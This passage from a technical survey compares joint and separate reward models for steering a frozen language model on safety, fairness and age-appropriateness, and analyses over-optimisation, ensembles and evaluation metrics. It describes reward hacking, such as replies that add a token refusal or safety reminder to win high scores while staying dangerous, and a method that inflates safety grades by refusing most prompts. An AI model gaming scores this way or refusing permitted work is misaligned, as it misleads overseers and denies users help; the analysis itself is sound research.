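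Classifiers guided C3TG's rewriting and also measured its success, which biases the measurement in its favour. Human raters scored C3TG and prompting almost equally on attribute control for those stories (4.74 and 4.73 out of 5), but found C3TG's text more fluent.

### The argument for joint training

So far, each control has had its own reward model, trained independently of the others. GenARM does this with autoregressive reward models. Lin and colleagues argue that independently trained models can conflict when the system combines them, so the text doesn't match the balance the user asked for. They propose PARM, a single reward model that takes the weight given to each control as an input.

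In theory, separate training should cost nothing, since tilting by a weighted sum just multiplies one factor per control. But joint training doesn't aim at the same sum. Suppose 99 per cent of labellers prefer reply A to reply B for safety, and 40 per cent prefer A for helpfulness. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A leads by 4.60 on safety and trails by 0.41 on helpfulness. With equal weights, the separate models give A a combined lead of:

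0.5 × 4.60 − 0.5 × 0.41 = 2.10

That corresponds to preferring A 89 per cent of the time. A joint model trained on both sets of labels with equal weights learns the average vote for this pair, which is 69.5 per cent. If the safety vote rises to 99.9 per cent, the separate models' combined preference rises to 96 per cent, while the joint model's rises only to 70 per cent.

In joint training, a control's weight acts as its share of the vote. This stops one control's extreme score from overwhelming the rest, but it also limits the influence of a nearly unanimous judgment that a reply is dangerous.

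### How PARM uses the weights

PARM has to adjust a model with billions of parameters in response to two or three weights. It builds on LoRA, a cheap way to fine-tune a model. LoRA freezes a large parameter matrix θ₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A. PARM puts a small square matrix W between them:

θ(w) = θ₀ + s · B · W(w) · A

Here w is the list of weights on the controls and s is a scaling constant. If θ₀ is 4,096 by 4,096, in Lin and colleagues' main set-up B is 4,096 by 8, A is 8 by 4,096, and W is 8 by 8. W consists of two 4-by-4 blocks, with zeros elsewhere. One block stays the same for all weights and captures what the controls have in common. The 16 numbers in the other block are a linear function of the weights. Changing the weights therefore changes only 16 numbers for each large matrix.

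Lin and colleagues prove that a full r-by-r matrix W can mix r² independent matrices built from B and A, while LoRA's plain product mixes only r. But for any single set of weights, B and W multiply into one thin matrix, so the result is an ordinary LoRA. W is useful because B and A must stay the same for every set of weights.

At each training step, the software draws random weights, takes a batch of comparisons for each control, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the weighted sum of the losses. During generation, PARM runs once per token however many controls there are.

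### Does joint training match the weights better?

Three papers compare GenARM with PARM for steering Alpaca-7B towards helpfulness and harmlessness. They report hypervolume, how much of the space of possible scores a method's frontier covers, and mean inner product, the average weighted score under the requested weights. Higher is better for both. The inner products appear to use different scales, so they are comparable only within a row.

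| Paper | Hypervolume: GenARM | Hypervolume: PARM | Inner product: GenARM | Inner product: PARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 99.34 | 113.38 | 0.80 | 2.59 |
| *UniARM* | 97.68 | 108.95 | 1.78 | 2.75 |
| *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* | 110.66 | 102.64 | 0.506 | 0.502 |

In Lin and colleagues' comparison, PARM beats GenARM by a modest margin on hypervolume and a very large one on inner product. Hypervolume doesn't depend on which weights produced which result. GenARM could apparently reach fairly good trade-offs, but not at the weights meant to produce them. Mismatched reward scales would cause this even if nothing were wrong with training the reward models separately.

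The original GenARM experiment had set the reward models' scales by hand. The constant β_r in the training loss was 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.01 for harmlessness. This affects the scale because fitting the same comparison takes a log-probability gap 50 times as large at 0.01 as at 0.5. The coefficient also ranged up to 5 for harmlessness but only up to 1 for helpfulness. With these settings, GenARM achieved a better frontier than averaging the parameters of tuned models and did about as well as retraining on the weighted rewards. Lin and colleagues instead used 0.01 for both reward models and weights that added up to one. They also trained PARM for two passes through the data and GenARM for one.

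Training time can't explain all of PARM's advantage over GenARM. When Lin and colleagues added humour as a third control, both methods trained for one pass, and PARM's hypervolume was 82.12 against GenARM's 44.38. Another of their experiments suggests that the design of the joint model matters a great deal. On the two-control task, a simpler joint model, in which the weights controlled the parameters less flexibly, had a hypervolume of 101.81, barely above GenARM's.

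*UniARM* reports gains of 18.5 per cent in hypervolume and 30.2 per cent in mean inner product over PARM, which is also a joint model. Compared with the paper's own run of GenARM, UniARM raised hypervolume by 32 per cent, from 97.68 to 129.16, and doubled the mean inner product from 1.78 to 3.58.

UniARM is meant to prevent the features for different controls from becoming entangled, which its authors see as PARM's weakness. It computes one set of internal features h for all controls, then stretches and shifts each feature according to the weights:

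h′ = (1 + γ) ⊙ h + η

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The system computes γ and η from a weighted blend of short descriptions of the controls.

UniARM also has a training loss that treats the reply with the higher weighted total score as the better one in each pair. This total is close to what the mean inner product measures, so the loss could inflate the result. But without it, UniARM still reached 123.53 and 3.23, well ahead of PARM. Removing the shared low-rank part as well lowered the figures to 99.52 and 2.20, both worse than PARM's. These experiments support the design of UniARM, but they don't isolate the effect of joint training.

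The third paper found that GenARM performed slightly better than PARM, with a larger gap when the base model had 65 billion parameters (a hypervolume of 262.23 against 221.96). The paper's own method, CAGE, changes how the scores combine. For each control, it sets a bonus for each candidate token, between zero and the control's weighted score, and the bonus counts against that control's result. CAGE adjusts the bonuses until no control's result would improve if only its own bonuses changed, then shifts each token's probability according to its total bonus.

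CAGE reached a hypervolume of 261.26 with separate reward models and 176.60 with a single model like PARM's. This gap probably overstates the advantage of separate models, because the two reward models that assign CAGE's rewards also grade the results. In a test with three controls, CAGE's hypervolume was 7.26, only slightly higher than GenARM's 7.17.

A fairer test of joint training would use the same data and training time for joint and separate reward models, put the separate scores on a common scale, and tune their weights on prompts outside the test set.

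### Conflicts inside a joint model

Joint training creates a conflict of its own, because an update that improves the model's scores for one control can make its scores for another worse. Banerjee and colleagues' ProSocialAlign tries to prevent this. It trains one reward model, with PARM's low-rank design, for sensitivity, empathy, a non-judgmental tone, truthfulness and helpfulness. For each of these it computes a gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. Two gradients conflict if their dot product is negative. In that case, the software removes the part of gᵢ that opposes gⱼ:

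gᵢ′ = gᵢ − (gᵢ · gⱼ / ‖gⱼ‖²) · gⱼ

If two controls have gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 1), the plain average is (0, 0.5), and a small step along it does not improve the first control. The correction changes the gradients to (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.25, 0.75), and a small step along it improves both controls.

With a Llama 3 model, ProSocialAlign's mean inner product ranged from 0.763 to 0.829 on five test sets, against 0.576 to 0.692 for a version that summed the losses. But that version also lacked the part of the system that reduces harmful behaviour by changing the base model's parameters. This part alone, with no reward model, beat the summed version on four of the five sets. With a Mistral model, a different way of merging the gradients beat ProSocialAlign on three sets. The results therefore support the system as a whole more than the gradient correction. Banerjee and colleagues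 also didn't compare ProSocialAlign with separately trained reward models, which share no parameters and so have no conflicting gradients.

### What separate models make easier

Speed is the best-supported advantage of a joint model. With three controls and a base model of 13 billion parameters, UniARM and PARM both took 8.69 seconds to generate 128 tokens, compared with 18.61 seconds for GenARM.

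Suppose the operator of the homework assistant wants a fourth control, against promoting gambling. With separate models, one team can train a model for it, check its scores and add them to the sum. The safety, fairness and age models don't change, so earlier checks of their scores still hold, although the combined output needs new tests. PARM's linear function takes one number per control, so adding a fourth control requires retraining the joint model with data for all four. Since the controls share parameters, the operator also has to recheck the scores for the original three.

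Separate models are also easier to audit. If the assistant refuses a reasonable question, the operator can see which control lowered the answer's score and replace that model if it is biased. A joint model normally gives one score for the whole mixture. The operator can get a single control's score by putting all the weight on that control, but doing this for three controls takes three runs per token, which removes the speed advantage. These benefits of separate models follow from the design, and none of the experiments above tests them by adding or replacing a control in a working system.

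Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Merge and Guide*, describe a compromise in which developers train a value model for each objective, then merge the models' parameters according to the weight the user gives each objective, so that only one value model runs during generation. They also argue that merging language models that were each tuned on a single reward gives poor results, and that the tuning should take several objectives into account. That argument applies to merging parameters, which can fail even where adding scores works. Their full system also builds a new base model for each set of user weights, so an operator who can't change the base model could use only the merged value models.

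## How combined scores are over-optimised

Over-optimisation means selecting so strongly for an imperfect score that true quality falls. A system that compares more candidate replies finds ones with higher scores, and up to a point these are also better. Beyond that point, it mostly finds replies that the reward models have overrated.

In the homework example, best-of-N with the raw scores chose the plain account less and less often once there were more than four candidates. The average combined score kept rising all the same:

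| Candidates | Average combined score | Chance of the plain account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.01 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 1.19 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 1.42 | 0.12 |

With up to four candidates, selection mainly removes the graphic account and the stereotype, which are rightly scored low. Beyond four, it mainly increases the chance of a refusal. Lowering β in tilting has the same effect. The chance of the plain account rises from 0.30 without tilting to 0.38 at β = 1.2, then falls to 0.06 at β = 0.25.

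Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) show in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that the damage from over-optimisation depends on exp(error/β). If β is 0.5 and a reward model overrates a reply by 1 point, tilting makes that reply 7.4 times too likely relative to a correctly scored one. Halving β raises the factor to 55.

### Does quality always fall?

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare over-optimisation to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. They call the rise and fall of true quality inevitable for a broad class of methods that includes best-of-N, but their theorem also allows other outcomes. As N grows, average quality may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing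 the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a simple case with no decline. If a reward model overrates every reply by the same amount, it still ranks them perfectly, so extra candidates do no harm.

Quality can turn more than once as N grows, although Khalaf and colleagues also claim that it turns at most once, however scores and quality are related. Let u be a reply's rank by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let its true quality be u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰, which meets their theorem's conditions. The average quality under best-of-N is then N/(N+1) − N/(N+10) + N/(N+100). This rises to 0.55 at N = 4, falls to 0.45 at N = 26 and rises again to 0.71 at N = 200, so it turns twice. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove the more careful result that the curve for best-of-N has no more turning points than the curve that relates quality to rank.

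The reward model's accuracy matters most at the very top of its range. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the highest-scoring 1 per cent of replies nearly half the time. Gui and colleagues analyse scores that equal true quality plus a random error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, adding candidates keeps improving quality. If very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution, quality can level off or even fall back to the base model's average. Even normally distributed errors can make selection worse than picking a reply at random if they are largest for the worst replies. A safety model that is least reliable on the most harmful replies would have this problem.

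They also tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, using up to 32 candidate replies. In six of the 65 combinations, all involving writing code, the top-scoring eighth of replies were worse than average. One of these reward models gave its best results with two candidates, and three others gave worse results with two or more candidates than with one. Over-optimisation was therefore rare in this test, but the test included no safety, fairness or age scores, and it can't show what would happen with more than 32 candidates.

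### Finding the stopping point

HedgeTune, the method that Khalaf and colleagues propose, looks for the N at which true quality peaks. It needs a set of replies with both an ordinary score and a trusted one, which might come from a stronger judge model. The software converts the ordinary scores to ranks u between 0 and 1. Under best-of-N, the winner's rank has the probability density N·u^(N−1), so the average true quality is:

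Q(N) = ∫₀¹ q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du

Here q(u) is the average trusted score of replies at rank u. At the peak, the slope of Q is zero, which gives the equation HedgeTune solves:

∫₀¹ q(u) · (1 + N log u) · u^(N−1) du = 0

Suppose that quality equals rank for the lower 90 per cent of replies, and that the top 10 per cent are overrated and have a quality of zero. The average quality with N candidates, Q(N), is then N/(N+1) · 0.9^(N+1). Its slope is zero at N = 2.6, so HedgeTune rounds to three candidates, which gives an average quality of 0.49. With 20 candidates, the average would be 0.10.

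The method can also tune a softer rule that draws one of the N candidates with probabilities proportional to exp(score/β). In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 replies to a single prompt and reversed the relation between score and quality for the top 5 per cent. With about 50 or more candidates, the tuned soft rule achieved about 10 per cent more true reward than best-of-N. They also trained small reward models to imitate a larger one and found the peak whenever there was one. When a small model's scores ran opposite to the larger one's across the whole range, the best setting was to ignore the small model's scores.

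*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes the improvement over ordinary best-of-N as limited, probably because best-of-N already stays close to the base model unless N is very large. Using a single N for all prompts is also a compromise, since the reward models may be reliable on soup recipes but unreliable on history.

### When best-of-N stops being optimal

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how far best-of-N falls short of a better policy that the operator would like to match. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, the shortfall in true reward is at most:

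R · C/N + ε · √N

R is the highest possible reward, C measures how much rarer the better policy's replies are under the base model, and ε is the reward model's typical error on the base model's replies. As N grows, the first term shrinks because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good reply, while the second grows because the sample also contains more overrated replies. With R = 1, C = 5 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.53 for 10 candidates, 0.15 for 100 and 0.32 for 1,000.

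Even with the best N, this bound shrinks slowly as the reward model improves. Cutting ε to a tenth cuts the bound only to about a fifth, whereas the best possible method's bound would fall to a tenth. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N does perform this badly in some cases. Best-of-N matches the best possible rate under a stronger condition, which limits how much more likely the better policy can make any single reply.

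Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, replaces the exponential in tilting with a straight line:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · max(0, (r(x,y) − λ)/β)

where λ is a number that makes the probabilities add up to one. An overrated reply therefore gains probability in proportion to its score instead of exponentially. With the raw scores in the homework example and β at 0.5, λ is −0.25. The plain account gets 49 per cent, the refusal 36 and the stereotype 15, compared with 27, 63 and 8 under ordinary tilting. (The same β doesn't mean the same strength in the two formulas, and a small enough β would still give a refusal every time.) For a fixed β, the method has a guaranteed level of quality that holds however many candidates the system samples.

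*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) instead measures how often a reply beats one from the base model. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal by that measure. It still over-optimises when N is too large, and Sriraman and Block propose a variant that doesn't. They also say that well-tuned best-of-N mostly did better than InferenceTimePessimism in the earlier paper's experiments, either in quality or in how many samples it needed.

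Win rates suit helpfulness better than safety. Monteiro Paes and colleagues give the example of a reply that opens with a token refusal and then provides malicious instructions. That reply may beat one that provides them directly, but it is still dangerous. A high win rate therefore doesn't show that the chosen reply meets an operator's safety threshold.

### Several models of one control, or one model each of several controls

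All of this theory concerns a single reward. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) notes that earlier work had not examined how reward models with several objectives relate to reward hacking (exploiting a score's errors).

Whether three reward models are harder to exploit than one depends on whether they measure the same thing. Suppose a child asks how to get a stain out of a school shirt. One reply suggests soapy water. The other recommends mixing two cleaning products that together give off a poisonous gas, and adds a reminder to wear gloves. The first safety model has learned to give high scores to safety reminders, so it overrates the second reply by 6 points.

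| Reply | Safety model 1 | Safety model 2 | Safety model 3 | Fairness | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soapy water | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mixed products | 4 | −2 | −2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An ensemble is a group of reward models for the same control. The three safety models average 1 for the soapy water and 0 for the mixed products, so the ensemble picks the right reply. Combining only safety model 1 with the fairness and age models, at equal weights, gives the soapy water 0.67 and the mixed products 1.67, so the combined score picks the dangerous reply. The fairness and age models are both correct, since that reply contains no stereotype and a child could easily follow it, but neither checks for poisonous gas. Neither the max–min rule nor a safety threshold of zero catches the error, because both replies have a lowest score of 0.5.

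The same difference appears when every score has random error. Suppose errors and true quality are normally distributed with equal variance, and the errors are independent of true quality and of each other. With one safety model, half of the top-scoring candidate's lead over the average candidate is error. Averaging three safety models reduces that share to a quarter, because it shrinks the errors but not the differences in true safety. Averaging one model for each of three unrelated controls leaves the share at half, because it shrinks the true differences as much as the errors.

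Extra reward models also add chances for error. If each one badly overrates one reply in 100, a single model badly overrates at least one of 20 candidates 18 per cent of the time. With three models, the chance that at least one does so is 45 per cent.

An operator could use an ensemble of reward models for each control. Three controls with three models each would require nine reward models, and *From Curiosity to Caution* describes running several reward models as prohibitively expensive in practice. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles of five reward models, both for choosing among replies and for retraining. The ensembles were more robust than single models, especially when each member started from a separately pretrained language model. They didn't eliminate reward hacking, because their members made some of the same mistakes. Language models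 retrained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, while those retrained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues later explained this mathematically. If an ensemble's n members are right on average, the loss from their errors shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If they share a bias, the ensemble converges on the biased score instead. For example, three safety models that all reward reminders about gloves would all give the poisonous-gas answer a high score.

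### Learning how much to trust each score

SLOP, short for sharpened logarithmic opinion pool, uses trusted labels to decide how much each model should count. Wang and colleagues introduced it in the paper whose account of opinion pools came up earlier. It gives each reply the probability:

π(y|x) ∝ exp(Σᵢ ωᵢ · sᵢ(x,y))

The term sᵢ is either a reward model's score or the logarithm of the probability a language model gives the reply, so the formula multiplies the language models' probabilities, each raised to the power ωᵢ. Ordinary tilting gives the base model a power of 1 and each reward model a power of w_k/β. SLOP lets any power be zero, which ignores that model, or negative, which reverses its effect.

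The calibration works like this:

1. The base model writes several replies to each of a small set of prompts.
2. Every model in the pool scores each reply, and a trusted source gives it a true reward.
3. Starting with every power at 1, the software computes the probability of choosing each reply and the average true reward that results.
4. It adjusts the powers in small steps to raise this average, with an optional penalty on large powers.

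After that, the powers stay fixed and the system needs no more trusted labels. In use, it samples candidates from the base model, adjusts for the effect the base model's probabilities have already had on the sample, and draws one candidate.

Wang and colleagues first tested SLOP on multiple-choice science questions with images. The base model answered 63.4 per cent correctly. They paired it with a simulated reward model whose accuracy they could set, and calibrated the two models' powers on 200 questions. When the reward model was accurate, SLOP mostly followed it. When it was right less than about 40 per cent of the time, roughly the rate of random guessing, SLOP gave it a negative power and counted its choice of an answer as evidence against that answer. Without negative powers, SLOP ignored such a reward model and did about as well as the base model alone. They describe the version that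 also keeps the base model's power at 1 as essentially HedgeTune.

The second test combined scores from four small language models on school mathematics problems, again with 200 calibration examples. SLOP tended to beat best-of-N with any single model's score or with the plain sum of all four, and it improved more steadily as the number of candidates grew. When Gemma 3 wrote the answers, the calibration gave the strongest model, Phi-3.5, a power of 33.9 and Gemma's own probabilities a power of −0.04. When Phi-3.5 wrote the answers, every method improved the results only slightly.

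Neither test involved safety, fairness or age-appropriateness; the trusted reward in both was whether the answer was correct. An operator with three controls would need trusted labels for each control on the same replies, which comes to 12,000 labels for 200 prompts with 20 replies each. The operator would also have to choose weights again to combine the three labels into one true reward. Negative powers are also riskier with open-ended text. In a multiple-choice test, rejecting a wrong answer makes the right one more likely, but a reply isn't safe just because a bad safety model gives it a low score.

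Rare errors are also easy to miss during calibration, including with HedgeTune. If one reply in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the safety model, a calibration set of 4,000 replies has about a two-in-three chance of containing no such reply. Yet a system that compares 20 candidates per request would generate one about once in every 500 requests.

### Comparing candidates in pairs

Swiss-Knife needs no trusted labels for calibration. Instead, Karmakar and colleagues rely on the tournament and random draw described earlier. Leaving out the part for fluency, candidate i beats candidate j with the probability:

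P(i beats j) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ)/s)

Here μ is a candidate's combined score after normalisation, s grows with the uncertainty of the two scores, and Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If s is 1, a lead of 2 gives a 98 per cent chance of winning. Increasing the lead to 20 adds only about 2 percentage points, so an extremely high score gives a candidate almost no extra advantage in the matches.

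Their stability theorem compares this method with always taking the top score. If the top score always wins, a tiny error can completely switch the choice between two nearly tied candidates. With pairwise ratings followed by a random draw, the choice probabilities change by at most a fixed multiple of the largest error, so a small error has a small effect. The multiple is smaller when the draw is more random or the scores are more uncertain, and larger when there are more candidates.

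Much of this stability comes from the random draw, because the proof uses the fact that a draw with probabilities proportional to exp(score/β) is stable in this sense. The theorem also assumes that every candidate is matched against every other, but Swiss-Knife plays only 15 of the 21 possible matches between its seven candidates. A stable choice can still be bad if the reward model consistently overrates the same kind of reply.

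The draw in Swiss-Knife is very random. With the published settings, every candidate's chance of selection is between 5 and about 34 per cent. This limits both the harm from an overrated candidate and the benefit from an accurate score. It may also help explain why changing the weights had so little effect on the system's grades. Karmakar and colleagues acknowledge that the randomness sometimes lets through mildly harmful text, and suggest applying a harmfulness threshold before the draw.

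The test of Swiss-Knife's matches used 125 prompts, with harmlessness as the only control. The baseline chose from the same candidates but ignored uncertainty and settled each match outright. A judge model's average toxicity grade was 0.089 for the baseline and 0.047 for Swiss-Knife, which is 47 per cent lower. The number of highly toxic replies fell from nine to four, with no loss of quality. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall in the average toxicity grade runs from 0.007 to 0.079, so the true effect could be quite small. The judge's harmfulness grade also fell, from 0.068 to 0.041, but that difference could be due to chance.

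Both systems in this comparison used a tournament, so the result supports softer matches rather than pairwise comparison itself. Karmakar and colleagues add that some of the fall in toxicity may come from evasive answers to harmless prompts. The test also used only one control, so it can't show whether the method helps when several reward models make different errors.

Another experiment suggests that Swiss-Knife can't identify which scores are wrong. Shuffling the uncertainty estimates among the candidates did no measurable harm, but setting them all to zero lowered the overall grade by 0.025 compared with shuffling. The estimates seem to help only by making every match less decisive. They measure an adapter's confidence in its next token, which has little to do with whether its score is right. Karmakar and colleagues conclude that further gains would require an estimate of the reward model's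 own error. To build one, an operator would need trusted labels for every control.

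## Testing whether all the controls hold at once

Trusted labels can also show whether a finished system works. Suppose people check 100 replies from the homework assistant and find that 95 are safe, 95 are fair and 95 suit the child's age. The number that meet all three controls could be anywhere from 85, if every failure falls on a different reply, to 95, if the same five replies fail every control.

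The joint pass rate is the share of replies that meet every control. If three controls each hold in 95 per cent of replies and fail independently, the joint pass rate is 0.95³, or 85.7 per cent. When controls conflict, the rate is usually lower, because a reply that does well on one control is more likely to fail another. Adding controls widens the range of possible joint rates. Ten controls that each hold in 95 per cent of replies could all hold together in as few as 50 per cent. To find the joint rate, an operator has to check every control on the same replies.

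### What the usual measures leave out

Few papers on combined rewards report a joint pass rate. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues reported something close to one, counting a reply as a success only if it beat the original model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (2025) notes that researchers often evaluate each kind of method with metrics tailored to it, which makes the methods hard to compare.

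Son and colleagues use a worst-case win rate, which compares the lowest grade of each steered reply with the lowest grade of the unsteered model's reply. Suppose the steered reply gets 8 for helpfulness and 5 for harmlessness, and the unsteered one gets 4 and 9. The steered reply wins by 5 to 4, although harmlessness has fallen from 9 to 5. A reply can also win without being acceptable, since both of these would fail if the operator required at least 6 for each quality.

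The harmonic mean of three grades, 3/(1/a + 1/b + 1/c), drops sharply when one grade is low. Grades of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have an ordinary average of 0.7 but a harmonic mean of 0.54. However, researchers often apply it to grades already averaged across replies, which can hide bad replies. If one reply scores 1 for safety and 0 for age-appropriateness, and another scores 0 and 1, both averages are 0.5 and so is their harmonic mean. Two replies that each score 0.5 on both would get the same result.

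Karmakar and colleagues' figures for Swiss-Knife show a mild version of this. The three average grades for one set of 420 replies have a harmonic mean of 0.786. The paper reports 0.741 for the same replies, apparently because the researchers calculated the harmonic mean of each reply's grades and then averaged the results.

Hypervolume measures a whole set of weightings together. With two controls, each weighting gives a point on a graph, and the hypervolume is the total area covered by the rectangles between those points and a chosen reference point. If one weighting scores (0.9, 0.4), another scores (0.6, 0.7), and the reference point is (0, 0), the rectangles have areas of 0.36 and 0.42 and overlap by 0.24, so the hypervolume is 0.54. A third weighting that scored (0.5, 0.3) would not change it, so a system can have a good hypervolume and still behave badly at some settings. The hypervolume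 also depends on the units and the reference point, which is why the values in *UniARM* run from about 69 to 132 and those in Swiss-Knife's comparison are all below 1.

The mean inner product multiplies each control's score by its requested weight, adds the results and averages over weightings. If weights of (0.8, 0.2) produce scores of (3, 1), and weights of (0.2, 0.8) produce (1, 3), both inner products are 2.6. A system that scored (2.7, 2.7) whatever the weights would get 2.7, so the measure rewards high scores as well as scores that follow the weights.

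A more direct check on the weights is the rank correlation between a control's weight and its grade. If weights of 0, 0.5 and 1 on safety give safety grades of 0.90, 0.93 and 0.97, the correlation is 1. But grades of 0.960, 0.961 and 0.962 would also give a correlation of 1, so the size of the change matters too.

The refusal rate is the share of prompts that the system declines to answer. A rate of 30% may be too high or too low, depending on how many of the prompts should have been refused.

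### Swiss-Knife against five other methods

Karmakar and colleagues compared six methods on 120 prompts, 40 each for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. They ran every prompt under seven weightings, producing 840 replies per method. A judge model graded the replies on nine qualities, though two methods are each missing one grade. The researchers averaged these qualities into three grades between 0 and 1. Safety, for example, is 1 minus the average of toxicity and harmfulness. Rewarded Soups, one of the six methods, averages the parameters of models tuned for single controls.

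| Method | Quality | Safety | Honesty | Harmonic mean | Hypervolume | Swiss-Knife's win rate against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss-Knife | 0.800 | 0.964 | 0.677 | 0.797 | 0.580 | – |
| Frozen model alone | 0.696 | 0.975 | 0.651 | 0.750 | 0.495 | 62.7% |
| Best-of-7 | 0.674 | 0.977 | 0.651 | 0.742 | 0.471 | 65.8% |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.650 | 0.964 | 0.602 | 0.708 | 0.506 | 67.2% |
| ARGS | 0.607 | 0.972 | 0.586 | 0.685 | 0.396 | 72.1% |
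| Multi-objective decoding | 0.348 | 0.991 | 0.410 | 0.474 | 0.163 | 88.6% |

Multi-objective decoding got its high safety grade while refusing 66.6 per cent of prompts, as described earlier. Only a third of the prompts came from the harmlessness set, so even if it refused all of those, it also refused about half of the rest. Karmakar and colleagues left refusal out of the criteria for the safety grade so that a model could not maximise the grade by refusing everything, but a refusal can still score well because it contains nothing toxic or harmful. The harmonic mean reflects the problem because it includes the low grades for quality and honesty.

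Swiss-Knife had the best harmonic mean and the lowest refusal rate, 27.5 per cent compared with 29.9 per cent for the frozen model. Its safety grade was 0.011 lower than the frozen model's. All six safety grades lie between 0.964 and 0.991, so the prompts gave the methods little chance to differ on safety.

It isn't clear that the reward models produced Swiss-Knife's gain. A small instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, generates all of Swiss-Knife's text, while the row for the frozen model gives results for a different, larger Qwen model on its own. The comparison doesn't include the small model by itself. Swiss-Knife's quality grade was about 0.80 at every weighting, even with all the weight on harmlessness, as one would expect if much of the gain came from the small model.

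Rewarded Soups has a higher hypervolume than the frozen model but a lower harmonic mean. Its harmonic mean ranges from 0.543 to 0.763 across the seven weightings, and the worst weighting hardly affects the hypervolume.

Swiss-Knife's weights had little effect on its grades. The correlation between them was 0.21, and chance alone would produce one at least that strong about a third of the time. The published breakdown by control also seems to have swapped two of the weights. Its figures match the paper's own grades when the safety grades are paired with the honesty weight and the honesty grades with the harmlessness weight, but not when the pairing is as intended. With the correct pairing, the correlations are about 0.67 for safety, 0.21 for quality and slightly below zero for honesty, and the overall correlation rises to roughly 0.26, which is still not significant. For the version without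 normalisation, the correct pairing makes all three correlations negative.

Even the 0.67 correlation reflects a small effect, because Swiss-Knife's safety grade ranged only from 0.955 to 0.973. For Rewarded Soups, the same calculation gives a safety correlation of 0.95, with grades from 0.910 to 0.998. Its weights did steer the model, but its quality grade fell to 0.408 when all the weight was on harmlessness.

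The judge, the frozen model and the small model all belong to the Qwen family. If Qwen models share a bias toward a certain style, the judge may score that style higher, and grading more replies wouldn't correct for this. Karmakar and colleagues acknowledge the use of only one judge family as a limitation.

The judge also graded some qualities inconsistently. In a separate experiment, it graded replies from two identically configured runs. The correlation between the two sets of grades was 0.984 for harmfulness but only 0.268 for helpfulness. Averaging over hundreds of replies removes most of this noise, so the noise can't explain Swiss-Knife's lead, but a helpfulness grade for a single reply is unreliable. The significance tests appear to treat the 840 replies as independent, although each prompt appears seven times, so the lead is less certain than the published p-values indicate.

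### Choosing an evaluator

A judge model can hide the trade-off a test is meant to measure. In tests by Chittepu and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, while the scores from dedicated reward and cost models had a correlation of 0.13.

Suppose a stronger safety penalty raises a reply's true harmlessness from 6 to 8 and lowers its true helpfulness from 8 to 6. A judge whose two grades both reflect general quality may give 7 and 7 both before and after the change. The operator would conclude that the penalty has no effect. This may be why GPT-4o-mini's grades for best-of-20 hardly changed with the penalty.

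A high correlation doesn't prove that a judge is wrong, because some methods may really be worse at everything. A better check is to have people write pairs of replies that differ on only one control, such as two equally clear and harmless history answers, one of which repeats a stereotype. A good judge gives the two answers different fairness grades but similar grades on the other controls.

Chittepu and colleagues recommend the dedicated models for measuring the trade-off, but these have the opposite weakness of being closely related to the steering models, so they may share their mistakes. The team took both the training data for its steering models and its test prompts from BeaverTails, and the evaluators come from the same line of research. If a steering model and an evaluator both learned to reward safety reminders, the system will choose the reply that explains how to mix dangerous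 cleaning products and mentions gloves, and the evaluator will rate it as safe. Results are more convincing when both kinds of evaluator agree, as they do on Safe RLHF's lead over every method that left the model frozen.

*UniARM* links training and evaluation more closely. Public reward models for each goal picked the better reply in each training pair, and the same models appear to have scored the final results. If so, higher scores show that the system learned to produce replies that those models score highly, which may differ from the replies people prefer.

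In *CAREBench*, Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026) used three judge models from different companies to grade replies to 500 prompts about risks to children, such as grooming and emotional dependence on a chatbot. They weighted the judges to match human labels as closely as possible, which gave Claude Opus 4.6 a weight of 0.7. Another Claude model had the lowest failure rate of the seven models tested, 2.3 per cent. Being related to a judge could have helped it, but GPT-5.4 was also a judge and had the highest failure rate, 58 per cent.

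Human labels are imperfect too. When a second parent relabelled a sample of the CAREBench replies, the two parents agreed on 78 per cent of them. Evaluators' errors also accumulate in a joint pass rate. If three evaluators each wrongly fail 5 per cent of good replies, and their errors are independent, a perfect system would get a joint pass rate of 85.7 per cent. An operator should therefore measure each evaluator's errors against human labels before attributing failures to the system.

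### Running the controls alone, in pairs and together

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to combine separate reward models for safety, fairness and age-appropriateness on one frozen language model. The closest experiments combine other objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. *Pluralistic AI Alignment Requires Inference-Time Multi-Objective Control* lists fairness and harmlessness among the objectives a system may face, and distinguishes goals the system can trade off from constraints it must always meet.

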